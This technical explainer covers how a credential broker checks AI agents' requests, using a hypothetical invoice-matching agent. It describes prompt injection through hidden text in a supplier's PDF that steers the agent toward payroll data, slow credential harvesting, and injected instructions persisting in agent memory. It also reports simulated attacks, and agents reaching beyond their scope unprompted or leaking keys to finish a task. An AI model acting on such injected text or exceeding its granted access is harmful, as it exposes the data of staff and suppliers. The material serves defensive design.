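# Validating credential requests from AI agents

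## What happens when an AI agent asks for a credential?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the next action and carries it out through tools such as database queries, file searches and calls to other companies' services. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent sends its instructions and the information it has gathered to the model, which chooses a tool. The agent then calls the tool and adds the result to that information. The loop repeats until the model or the surrounding program ends the task.

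To use most of those tools, the agent has to present a credential, which is data that a service accepts as proof that its holder may use the service. Passwords, keys and certificates are credentials. The scope of a credential is the set of actions and resources it permits, so one credential might allow its holder to read a single table while another allows the holder to delete the whole database. A token is a credential with a limited lifetime and a limited set of actions. The broker is the system that receives an agent's request for a credential, checks the request, and issues or refuses the credential.

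In a hypothetical company, the finance department runs an invoice-matching agent. Each morning a clerk gives it a list of open orders, and the agent finds the supplier's invoice for each order and writes a short note recording the match. It has permission only to read the current month's invoices and write matching notes. It cannot make payments, and it has no need to access payroll records.

Outsiders write the invoices, though, and the model receives their text along with the clerk's instructions. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which text in its input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a supplier may be able to control what the agent does by hiding a sentence in a PDF.

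### What a static key proves

The quickest way to get the invoice agent running is to paste a long-lived key for the invoice database into the agent's configuration file. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a static key does not prove identity. The database only checks whether the string it receives matches the one on file, so it responds the same way whether the string came from the invoice agent, a clerk, or a thief.

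NIST also objects that static keys tend to open everything a service offers, with no way to grant narrower access. Long-lived tokens can carry some limits on scope, but they still offer no cryptographic proof that the right party is presenting them. People also leave both kinds of credential in configuration files and logs. These are called "bearer" credentials, and Posta (2026) points out in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that anyone who holds one can use it. He adds that an agent may give its key away with no attacker involved, by including it in a message to another program because that looks like a way to complete the task.

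Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agent identity. They also require that the language model never have access to credentials, so that injected text cannot make it disclose them. In an agent built this way, the surrounding program holds the credential and the model only picks the tool. This keeps the model from disclosing the credential but not from picking the wrong tool, and the database still has no information about who is calling or why. A broker can require that information before it releases a credential.

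### One request, from envelope to log

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes such a broker in enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish. Hartman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, wrote it alone after attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that held many companies' keys to AI providers. CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not itself a standard. Version 00 appeared in March 2026 and expired on 30 September 2026. The IETF's document tracker listed no later version in late August, and none seems to have appeared since. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further, since an IETF working group on workload identity adopted it and replaced it with its own version. In *Your AI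 Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman calls CB4A early-stage, and he reports no tests of it.

Suppose the invoice agent needs to read October's invoices. It already has a workload identity, which is an identity given to a running program rather than a person. In CB4A, this identity is a certificate that lasts an hour by default. The agent gets it only after attestation, a check of the running program by something outside it.

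The agent fills in a request envelope, a signed record of what it wants, for which task and for how long. In Hartman's sample envelope, an agent requests permission, valid for 60 seconds, to post a weekly summary in one Slack channel. The invoice agent would fill in a similar envelope with its identity, a request number, the time and the target (invoice database, action "read", resource "invoices, October 2026"). It would then justify the request with a reference to the clerk's task and a line of explanation, set the lifetime, again 60 seconds, and sign the envelope.

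The envelope goes to the policy decision point, the part of the broker that approves or refuses a request and holds no credentials. Hartman bases approval on the agent's identity, on whether the written policy permits this action on this service at this scope, and on how the request compares with the agent's baseline, a statistical record of its normal requests. Each request also has an approval tier. Low-risk requests go through automatically, in under 10 milliseconds by design, and riskier ones wait for human review. The policy decision point may also approve less than the agent asked for, such as only October's invoices when the invoice agent requests every invoice on file.

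Hartman sensibly forbids the policy decision point to weigh the agent's own justification, because an agent under an attacker's influence can write a very persuasive one. He reserves the justification for investigators after an incident, but he is not quite consistent about this, since the human approver of a riskier request also sees it and could be persuaded. Hartman's article for SANS also includes "Is the scope appropriate for the task?" among the questions that the policy decision point answers. It is hard to see how it could do so under this rule, because the task appears only in the part of the envelope that it must ignore.

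If the policy decision point approves the request, it signs its decision and sends it to the credential delivery point, the part of the broker that can reach the vault with the real keys. The delivery point acts only on signed decisions. It takes the real database key from the vault and uses it to mint a token, which means having the service issue a new, weaker credential. The token has only the approved scope and lifetime. The delivery point then wipes the real key from its memory. It can also tie the token to a private key that the agent has just generated, so that every call needs a fresh signature. This is called proof of possession, and it makes a copied token useless without the private key.

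This division of labour does more to limit the damage from a break-in than to prevent one. An attacker who breaks into the policy decision point gets no keys, and one who breaks into the delivery point can't approve requests. But an attacker who controlled both the policy decision point and an agent could presumably approve that agent's requests and collect the tokens.

The agent now calls the invoice database directly with its token, which expires after 60 seconds. The agent cannot renew the token, so it needs a new attestation and a new envelope to read the invoices again. Each step adds an entry to a log that neither half of the broker can alter, and the broker issues nothing while the log is unavailable.

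The full version includes all of this. Hartman's minimum configuration checks identity and written policy but leaves out baselines and proof of possession, even though his security section makes proof of possession mandatory.

### What the broker can still check after approval

CB4A can give an agent access by minting a credential, proxying each call, or lending the agent the real key. The three methods differ a good deal in how much the broker can still do after it approves a request.

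After the broker mints a token with a fixed scope and expiry, the agent uses it to access the database without going through the broker. In the token's 60 seconds, the invoice agent could read one invoice or all of October's, and the broker's record of the approval would look the same. Hartman suggests comparing the service's logs with the broker's afterwards. The broker can revoke a token early, but services cache authorization decisions for a while, so a revocation may take effect late. Hartman therefore relies mainly on short lifetimes.

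The service's token system also limits how narrow a token's scope can be. If the policy decision point approves access only to October's invoices, but the invoice database can issue tokens only for all invoices, the token will cover all of them.

With a proxy, the agent sends each call to the broker, which attaches the real key, forwards the call and passes back the response, so the agent never holds the key. The proxy can check every call and refuse a query for September's invoices, or stop a response that contains 4,000 rows when the agent needed one. However, it adds a network hop to each call and creates a single point of failure. The company also has to build a proxy that can interpret the format of every service behind it, which is probably the larger job.

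When an old service accepts nothing but the real key, the broker lends it to the agent and schedules its revocation. Until the key is revoked, the broker can check only what the service logs, and if the revocation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely. Hartman advises against lending keys for anything new. The practice is also hard to reconcile with his summary of the design, in which he writes that agents never hold real long-lived credentials.

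| Way of giving access | What the agent holds | What the broker can check after approval | How the broker can stop further use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxying each call | No real credential | Every call and every response | Refuse the next call |
| Minting a token | A short-lived token | The service's logs, after the fact | Revoke the token, or wait for it to expire |
| Lending the real key | The long-lived key | The service's logs, after the fact | Revoke the key at the service |

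Hartman recommends minting wherever a service supports it. Posta thinks most companies should put proxying first instead. His employer sells such a proxy, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument can be judged on its merits. Proof of possession requires the issuer to bind the token to a key and the service to check the signature on every call. If either fails to, the token is a bearer credential again, and Posta says most commercial online services never check.

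The two also disagree about which platforms let a broker mint tokens. Hartman includes GitHub, the code-hosting service, because it issues short-lived tokens to registered applications. Posta excludes it because a token that acts for a particular GitHub user requires that user's consent in a browser. Both are right about the case they have in mind. Posta prefers a proxy that stores every user's tokens, but admits that such a proxy is a very attractive target for attackers.

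Most of this argument is about theft, but for the invoice agent, the stronger reason to use a proxy may be that the proxy can inspect its calls. If the company wants to keep the agent from reading September's invoices, and its database can't issue a token for October alone, it needs something between the agent and the database to check each request, no matter how well its tokens are protected from theft.

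### Three requests that should fail

Suppose first that an impostor asks for a credential. A script on another machine in the finance department sends the broker an envelope in the invoice agent's name, asking for read-only access to October's invoices for 60 seconds. Nothing in the request reveals the impostor, so the broker has to establish which program sent the envelope and on whose authority that program is acting.

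On another day, the real agent requests a token for payroll data because a supplier has hidden an instruction in a PDF, in white text on a white page, to confirm the bank details against staff salary records. A broker that checked only identity and authority would issue the token, because the agent's certificate is genuine, its signature is valid, and a real clerk started the task. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them.

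An agent can also make an inappropriate request without an attacker's involvement. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions can try several unpredictable routes to a goal and use unexpected data on the way. For example, an agent that cannot match a freelancer's invoice might try payroll without being told to. Whether or not an attacker is involved, the broker needs to check that the request fits the agent's job. Reading the logs later is a poor substitute, because the entries would show a genuine agent with a valid token. In its coverage of official guidance on agents, the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech describes how a compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments and still appear legitimate in the audit log.

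The last case, harvesting, is harder to spot. The real agent collects more credentials than its task needs. For example, the clerk's list has 40 orders on it, but the agent asks for October's invoices from 600 suppliers in an afternoon, one supplier at a time. Each envelope names the right database, month and action, so each request passes. Together, the tokens give access to the prices and bank details of everyone the company buys from. An agent can also harvest slowly over weeks, or several agents can share the work. Because no single request is wrong, the broker has to examine the whole series of requests.

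Short credential lifetimes protect less against an attacker who steers the agent than against one who steals a token. Hartman gives the example of an agent that reads cloud metrics, queries a database, opens a support ticket and posts a message. He argues that an attacker who compromises it midway gets only one read-only token that expires in under a minute, since the other credentials do not exist yet. This is true if the attacker has only copied the token, but one who steers the agent through injected text can have it request the other three credentials. The broker may well issue them, because they all belong to the agent's job.

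### Why a fixed program is easier to check

Ordinary software can misbehave in all of these ways too, but a broker can catch it much more easily. For example, a program that exports the day's sales at two in the morning calls the same two services in the same order every night. An administrator can list what it needs when it is installed, and any other request is cause for alarm.

An agent chooses its own calls, and the access it needs changes with the task. In Hartman's example, an agent needs to post in Slack for one job and needs administrator rights on GitHub for the next. A fixed scope that covers both jobs is far too wide for either. The user who set the task is usually absent when the agent makes its request, so they can't confirm that the request is what they intended.

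To take over the sales export, an attacker has to alter its code or steal its key, and a check on the program's identity might catch that. But an attacker can take over the invoice agent just by sending it a malicious invoice, which an identity check would miss because the agent still runs the same code on the same machine with a valid certificate.

Security engineers would normally apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets no more access than its work requires. In the February NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to apply that rule to an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. NIST's August post recommends tight scopes and names several standards that can express them, but it does not explain how to write one for work that isn't known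 in advance.

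## How does the broker know which agent is asking?

The impostor script in the finance department can write the invoice agent's name into its own envelope. To catch it, the broker needs evidence about the sender that the sender did not write, which attestation provides.

The most mature way for the broker to identify an agent is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving identities to running programs. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines relevant to AI agent identity. They grouped SPIFFE with related IETF work and judged only that entry production-ready. They also noted that it covers identity but not authorization.

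### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIRE is the reference software for SPIFFE. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, SPIRE consists of a central server and a small program on every machine, called the SPIRE agent. Despite its name, the SPIRE agent only follows fixed rules and contains no language model.

The machine has to prove its identity first. On a server rented from Amazon, the SPIRE agent fetches an Amazon document that identifies that server. It sends the document to the SPIRE server, which confirms it with Amazon. On a company's own hardware, the proof can be a private key inside a security chip, or a one-time code that an administrator supplies during installation.

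The SPIRE server then gives the SPIRE agent its own identity and sends it the registration entries for that machine. A registration entry is an administrator's record of one program's identity and the properties a process must have to receive it. SPIFFE calls these properties selectors. For each entry, the SPIRE agent has the server sign a certificate and stores the certificate until a program requests it.

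When the invoice agent starts, it connects to the SPIRE agent on its machine and requests its identity without giving a password or a name. The SPIRE agent uses the operating system to identify the process at the other end of the connection, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user account. If these properties match an entry's selectors, the SPIRE agent sends the certificate for that entry.

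The certificate links the invoice agent's name to a public key. The agent signs its envelopes with the matching private key and attaches the certificate, so the broker can check both the SPIRE server's signature on the certificate and the agent's signature on the envelope. According to a post on youngju.dev (2026), an engineer's blog, short lifetimes and automatic renewal limit the damage from a leak to minutes. With the one-hour default in Hartman's CB4A, the damage could last much longer.

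### Registering the invoice agent

An administrator could register the invoice agent with a command like this one, which follows the pattern in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*:

```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.com/finance-server \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent \
    -selector unix:user:invoice-agent \
    -selector unix:path:/opt/invoice-agent/run \
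    -selector unix:sha256:<hash of the program file>
```

The parent ID names the machine on which the invoice agent may run, and the SPIFFE ID is the identity the agent will receive. The selectors require the process to run under the user account "invoice-agent", from a specific file with a specific SHA-256 hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes whenever the file changes. *Agent plugin*, the SPIRE documentation for these selectors, explains that an administrator must turn on an extra setting for the file checks and let the SPIRE agent inspect other users' processes.

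The impostor script runs on another machine. If that machine has no SPIRE agent, the script has nowhere to get a certificate. If it does have one, the script still fails, because the SPIRE server sent the invoice agent's entry only to the machine called finance-server.

Suppose the attacker then gets the script onto finance-server and runs it under a clerk's account. The SPIRE agent there does hold the right certificate, but the script has the wrong account, file and hash. SPIRE would refuse it for any one of these mismatches, since a process must match every selector on the entry, as Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* points out. The script could still attach a copied certificate to its envelope, but it couldn't sign the envelope with the invoice agent's private key, so the broker would refuse the request.

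These selectors are weaker if the company wrote the invoice agent in Python, because the operating system then reports the program file as the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The path and hash would match any script that uses the same interpreter, and only the user account would distinguish the invoice agent from an impostor. If the agent has a tool for running code, a script that it runs on an attacker's instructions would match the user account too.

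SPIRE can also check which container image a program comes from, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. (A container packages a program with everything it needs to run.) But any other program inside that container would pass the same check. The company can reliably identify the agent only if it gives the agent an account or container that nothing else uses.

The result also depends on the machine's security. The SPIRE agent stores certificates for all the programs on its machine, so an attacker with administrator rights there could presumably take them all.

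### When a platform vouches for the agent

Some agents run where the company can't install a SPIRE agent, such as on GitHub's build service, which runs jobs on GitHub's own machines. GitHub can sign a short-lived token that records which code repository started the job. The broker uses identity federation when it accepts this token in place of a stored key. *spire-identity-exchange*, a program that works alongside SPIRE, checks GitHub's tokens and turns their contents into selectors.

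The platform's token contains signed statements called claims. The broker has to check four of them:

| Claim | What it records | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The platform that signed the token | An attacker signs a token with their own key |
| Audience | The service for which the platform made the token | Another service receives the token and passes it on to the broker |
| Subject | The account, repository or branch that started the job | Another customer of the same platform poses as the company |
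| Expiry | The time after which the token is invalid | Someone finds an old token in a log and uses it |

The subject is easy to overlook, because a token with the wrong subject can still look valid. Every customer of GitHub's public service gets tokens from the same issuer, and a job can request any audience. A stranger could therefore get a fresh token with the right issuer and audience by running a job in their own repository. Only the subject would show that the token came from the wrong repository. A loose rule for the subject is also risky. If the broker accepts any branch of the company's repository, anyone who can create a branch there can obtain the agent's identity.

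Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured what happens without an expiry or issuer check. They simulated a group of organizations whose agents handle student records, and used faulty certificates rather than platform tokens. With no expiry check, an attacker with an expired certificate failed in 54% of trials, and only because the language model happened to refuse. With no issuer check, an attacker using a certificate that one organization's authority had issued for another organization's agent failed in 75% of trials. When ordinary code made the checks, both attacks failed in every trial. The simulation kept the expiry date outside the signed part of the certificate, so a real attacker might have been able to change it, whereas the signature on a platform's token covers all four claims.

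A platform token identifies the job but not the program inside it. If the job installs a malicious software package, the package may be able to request the same token as the agent.

An agent may also send the broker several proofs at once, such as a SPIFFE certificate, a platform token and a token from the clerk. *Heterogeneous Credential Verification for Workload and Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft from Huawei (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), warns that someone on the network path could remove the strongest proof, leaving the broker to decide from the others. It proposes that the agent sign a list of everything it sent, which would let the broker detect a missing proof. If the broker can't reach the service that verifies a proof, the draft requires the broker to record the result as "indeterminate", never as "valid".

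### Replayed requests and stolen tokens

A valid signature shows that the invoice agent signed an envelope at some point, but not that the agent just sent it. An attacker could record the envelope and send it again, which is called a replay attack.

The broker can stop an attacker from replaying a recorded answer by using a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. It sends the nonce to the agent, which signs it together with the request. The broker then checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and never accepts that nonce again. A replayed answer fails because the broker now expects a different number. Without a nonce, the broker has to rely on the time and request number that the agent wrote in the envelope, and remember every request number until its envelope is too old to accept.

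A nonce doesn't stop an attacker who relays messages as they happen. Suppose the attacker gets the invoice agent to connect to a server that poses as the broker. The server could pass the real broker's nonce to the agent and send the agent's signed answer back to the broker. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design modelled on the passkeys people use to log in without passwords, prevents this by including the service's address in what the agent signs. The program around the model takes the address from the live connection, so injected text can't change it. The agent's answer would therefore contain the address of the attacker's server, and the real broker would refuse it.

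A token can be stolen once the broker has issued it. Proof of possession makes a stolen token useless without the matching private key. RFC 9449, published by the IETF in 2023, defines a method for this called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). With DPoP, the invoice agent sends its public key with its token request, and the issuer writes a hash of that key into the token.

With every call to the database, the agent sends the token and a newly signed proof. The proof contains the public key, the method and address of the call, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The database checks the signature, confirms that the public key matches the key hash in the token, and confirms that the proof is recent and was made for this call.

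A thief who copied both the token and a proof could still repeat the same call for a short time. The database can prevent most of these repeats by storing the unique numbers it has accepted, or by requiring each proof to include a nonce that it issued. The proof also leaves out the body of the call, which would usually contain the database query, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the query.

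SPIFFE certificates offer similar protection, because the program proves that it has the private key whenever it opens a connection. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) demonstrates this with separate certificates for an agent and a document service. SPIFFE identities also come as signed tokens, for cases where equipment such as a load balancer breaks the direct connection between the two programs. A thief can reuse a stolen token until it expires, so youngju.dev recommends tokens only where certificates won't work.

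### Keeping the key away from the agent

Proof of possession protects the token only as long as the private key stays secret. If an attacker can read the file or memory that holds the key, they can copy the key along with the token.

In Ganesan's design, the agent never has access to its keys. A separate program, the authenticator, generates them inside secure hardware that can sign messages but cannot release a key. Each agent has a different key for every service, so its key for the invoice database doesn't work on the payroll system. The signed answer includes a counter that must increase with every use. If the counter is not higher than the last one the service received, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived token with DPoP.

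Ganesan also grades how well the hardware protects a key, from level 0 to level 3. Ordinary software keys are at level 0, and a cloud workload identity on its own reaches level 1. Level 2 requires a dedicated security chip, and level 3 requires hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A company could then require level 2 for write access to the invoice database, without needing a separate rule for each manufacturer's chip.

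Secure hardware stops malware from copying a key, but malware can still request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator therefore has to identify the process making each request, much as the SPIRE agent does, and it signs only for processes it launched itself. Ganesan admits that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights defeats the check.

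Ganesan has not built a full version of this design and reports no measurements, so nobody knows yet how well it works or how much it slows an agent down.

### Identifying agents from other companies

A broker that uses SPIRE or platform tokens has to know in advance which authorities to trust. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for agents to identify each other without a central authority. Each agent has a decentralized identifier, a name whose owner publishes the matching public key on the Ethereum blockchain. Outside parties examine the agent and sign statements about it. They confirm which model it uses by looking for a watermark, a detectable pattern in the text it generates. They also call its tools and run benchmark tests.

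To check the agent, another party sends it a nonce, which the agent signs together with the statements. The other party then looks up the agent's public key, checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that it trusts whoever signed the statements. This "decentralized" system still relies on some authorities, because the party doing the checking needs a list of trusted signers.

AgentDID also lets the other party test the agent's current state. That party can give the agent a small timed task that requires certain tools, or compare hashes of their conversation so far to check whether the agent has lost part of it.

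Xu and colleagues measured speed and cost but ran no attacks. Registration took about 15 seconds on a test network and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main one. An identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly because of the blockchain, and the whole process took about 13.5 seconds. These times barely changed when the number of agent pairs running at once rose from one to 50. An identity check of 6.5 seconds is slow for a broker that issues 60-second tokens and, in Hartman's design, approves low-risk requests in under 10 milliseconds.

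Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof of security. It is fairly convincing about an impostor who lacks the agent's private key, but much less so about an agent under an attacker's control, which they include among the threats. The proof treats a false hash of the conversation as a forged signature. However, the agent already has the key, so it can sign whatever hash the other party expects without forging anything.

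This system would be mostly unnecessary for the invoice agent, because the company runs both the agent and the broker and can simply register the agent. It makes more sense for agents from companies that have no prior relationship.

### Which attackers an identity check stops

The best evidence on this comes from Nguyen and Husain, who ran 14 attacks against their simulated organizations. They worded each attack in five ways and tried each wording three times on each of five language models, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of models judged whether each attack had failed.

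They then added their defences one at a time. The identity layer requires every request to have a valid signature from some key. The certificate layer requires a recognized authority to have vouched for that key, and checks the issuer, the expiry date and revocation. The attestation layer compares the agent's model, one of its tools and its system prompt with approved versions. (A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.) The table gives the percentage of trials in which selected attacks failed:

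| Attack | No defence | Identity | Certificates added | Attestation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's record | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An impersonator uses a certificate from an unrecognized authority | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| A compromised partner organization sends a hidden payload | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 |
| Someone swaps the agent's model for another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
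| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27 | 27 (inferred) | 27 (inferred) | 100 |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| An agent follows orders to leak another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 |
| Advising notes contain a hidden instruction | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 |

On its own, the identity layer reliably stopped only the outsider with no key. Anyone can generate a key and sign a request with it, so a signature identifies the agent only if an authority the broker trusts has linked the key to a name, as SPIRE does with its certificates. The leaking agent also seems to fail more often with each layer, but Nguyen and Husain found no mechanism for this and treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise.

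The 100% figures for the code-based checks are believable because those checks don't depend on the model. The other figures are less reliable. Nguyen and Husain used fairly old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones might refuse more or fewer attacks on their own. Overloaded models may also have returned empty replies in some of the trials with no defence or only the identity layer.

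The simulation also did not test the impostor who matters most to the invoice agent, one with a genuine stolen certificate. Nguyen and Husain call one of their attacks "stolen certificate", but that attack used a certificate from an unrecognized authority. They argue that a thief with a genuine certificate but no private key would fail because the thief couldn't produce a valid signature. The reasoning is sound, but they didn't test it. The simulation ran as a single process, so it sent no signatures over a network.

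The signature and certificate checks together took about 0.15 milliseconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for AgentDID, but a real broker would take longer because of network delays. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without the defences and 92% with all of them on, so the defences did not hinder normal work.

The attestation layer goes further than SPIRE by checking the model and its standing instructions. A version that Nguyen and Husain released separately lets one organization check another's agents this way. But the reports come from the machine that runs the agent, and an attacker who controls that machine can falsify them.

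### What a valid identity leaves open

When the hidden instruction in the PDF leads the invoice agent to request payroll data, every identity check still passes, including the nonce and the DPoP proof. These results are correct, because the request does come from the invoice agent.

Otsuka and colleagues say the main limit of workload identity is that it proves a trusted process is making the request, but not what the process will do next. Checking the system prompt doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can hide text in an invoice without changing the system prompt, and the company can't keep an approved hash of every invoice a supplier might send. This is why the attacks with a hidden instruction in Nguyen and Husain's simulation failed about half the time with or without attestation. Ganesan also accepts that an attacker who steers the agent can still misuse any service the agent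 has permission to use.

Identity checks are also less precise when several agents share a process. For example, the company might run the invoice agent and a payroll agent as two roles inside one program. Both roles then run in the same operating system process, so the SPIRE agent can't tell them apart. If their shared identity is allowed to request payroll data, a malicious invoice can lead the invoice agent to request it. Giving each role its own key would help only if neither role could read or use the other's. The company would do better to run the agents as separate processes under separate accounts.

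Copies of the same agent cause a milder version of this problem. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of copies, but this depends on how the administrator registers them. If ten copies match the same entry, they all get the same name, and the broker's log won't show which copy made a request.

A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them.

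### A new identity for each session

One approach is to give an agent a new identity for each job. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* argues for this, with the agent receiving its authority when the job starts and losing it when the job ends. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running agents, describes a related arrangement in which each running copy of an agent gets its own credential, linked to one permanent agent identity.

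This does make the log more useful. If Tuesday's invoice run behaves strangely, the company can find every request that run made and cut off the run without stopping the others. But the cut-off may not be immediate. In TrueFoundry's version, a copy that loses its registration keeps its current certificate until the next renewal.

Session identities do little against prompt injection. The invoice agent reads the malicious PDF after receiving its session identity, which remains valid. The attack may also outlast the session, because many agents keep notes or memories from one job to the next. Unmitigated Risk warns that current systems don't enforce proper boundaries here. An agent that saves the hidden instruction on Monday could follow it on Tuesday with a new certificate, so the company also has to clear or check the agent's memory.

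The new identity is also only as reliable as the evidence for it. SPIRE can confirm details that the operating system tracks, such as which process or container is running, but the operating system doesn't track sessions inside a long-running program. Unless each session gets its own process or container, the broker has to rely on the program to identify which session is asking.

A session identity should not replace the permanent one, because the broker compares each request with the agent's baseline, and an agent whose name changed every session would never build one up. TrueFoundry combines a permanent name with a separate credential for each copy, which is the better choice. However, the broker still can't tell from these which clerk, if any, started the job.

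## How does the broker know on whose authority the agent is asking?

The invoice agent reads invoices only on behalf of someone who has the right to read them. The broker therefore needs evidence from the clerk as well as from the agent, and the token it issues should name both.

Many online services use OAuth, an IETF framework that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. Under OAuth, an agent working for a clerk can use either impersonation or delegation.

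### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that impersonates the clerk gets a token with only the clerk's name in it, so the invoice database treats every call as the clerk's own. With delegation, the clerk lets the agent act for them within limits, and the token names both the clerk and the agent.

An impersonation token can be just as narrow and short-lived as a delegation token, so the agent may have the same access either way. But with impersonation, the log contains only the clerk's name, so if 300 matching notes turn out to be wrong, no one can tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent wrote them. The notes system also can't block the agent without blocking the clerk.

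Impersonation is still common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and calls for delegation instead. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest case because they can click through pages where the clerk has already logged in, so they may never ask the broker for a token.

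### Trading the clerk's token for a new one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade the tokens it has for the one it needs. In the invoice example, the clerk logs in through the company's identity provider, the service that handles employee logins, and gets a token that only the broker accepts. The program around the agent's model then sends the broker a request with four main parts:

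| Part of the request | What the invoice agent sends | What it tells the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | The clerk's login token | For whom the agent is acting |
| Actor token | A signed token with the agent's identity | Who will use the new token |
| Audience | The invoice database | Where the new token should work |
| Scope | Read October's invoices | What the new token should permit |

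The broker checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token. Decoded, the invoice agent's token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://broker.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent"
  },
  "scope": "invoices.2026-10.read",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363660
}
```

The "sub" (subject) claim names the clerk, whose rights the agent is using. The "act" (actor) claim names the agent. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds, 60 seconds apart.

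The actor token is optional in RFC 8693, and without it the exchange can produce only an impersonation token. An agent could therefore keep its own name out of the database's log by omitting the actor token. To ensure delegation, a broker has to refuse any agent's request that lacks one.

Jones and colleagues also let each company decide whether the program making the request must prove its identity. They warn that without this proof, anyone who steals the clerk's token can exchange it for other tokens. The invoice agent can already prove its identity with its SPIRE certificate, so the broker has no good reason to skip the check.

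A scope request can also be wider than it looks. If it names two services and two actions, it covers both actions at both services. An agent that requests "read" and "write" for the invoice database and the notes system together is requesting permission to alter invoices. It should instead request two tokens, one for each service.

The clerk's token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which names a program allowed to act for the clerk. This lets the broker refuse any other agent that gets hold of the token. But the claim doesn't limit what the agent may do or for which task, so the broker needs that information from somewhere else.

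### What the broker may issue

RFC 8693 leaves the choice of scope to the broker's policy. A safe policy issues only what four sets have in common:

issued scope = requested scope ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's registered rights ∩ task grant

The symbol ∩ means "the part that both sets share". The task grant is the record of what the current task permits.

Suppose the clerk may read and write the ledger, read every invoice, and write matching notes. The agent's registration allows it only to read the current month's invoices and write notes. Today the clerk wants a list of October orders that have no invoice yet, so the task grant covers only reading October's invoices.

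| The agent requests | Clerk's rights | Agent's registered rights | Task grant | The broker issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read October's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Read October's invoices |
| Read all invoices | Yes | October only | October only | Read October's invoices |
| Write matching notes | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Write to the ledger | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| Read payroll records | No | No | No | Nothing |

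When the broker issues a narrower scope than the agent requested, RFC 8693 requires the broker to state the issued scope, so the agent doesn't have to discover the difference from a failed call.

The request for payroll records would fail even if the clerk could read them, because the agent's registration doesn't include them. The user's rights also limit the agent. It can't read invoices for an intern who isn't allowed to read them, even if its registration includes them.

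The rule is much less useful for a general-purpose assistant. If the company registers an assistant for everything its users can do, its registered rights exclude nothing, and only the task grant can limit it to less than the user's full access.

It is also unclear whose rights to use when several people share an agent. If three clerks with different rights instruct the invoice agent in one chat channel where they all see its answers, the cautious choice is to use only the rights that all three have. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a group.

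### When one agent calls another

Some suppliers send photographs of their invoices. Suppose the invoice agent passes one to a scanning agent, which the company also uses for contracts. The scanning agent needs its own token to fetch the photograph from the database.

If the broker worked out that token from the clerk's rights and the scanning agent's registration alone, the token might cover contracts, provided that the clerk is allowed to read them. The invoice agent could then reach contracts through the scanning agent, although it can't get a token for them itself. To prevent this, the broker has to start from the authority that the invoice agent already has:

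Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ∩ Rₖ ∩ Aₖ ∩ Tₖ

Here S₀ is the clerk's set of rights, and Sₖ is the authority of the k-th agent in the chain. Rₖ is what that agent requests, Aₖ is what its registration allows, and Tₖ is what its part of the task permits. In this example, S₁ is permission to read October's invoices and S₂ is permission to read one photographed invoice. Authority can only stay the same or shrink from one step to the next.

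RFC 8693 can record such a chain by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```
"sub": "clerk@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/scanning-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

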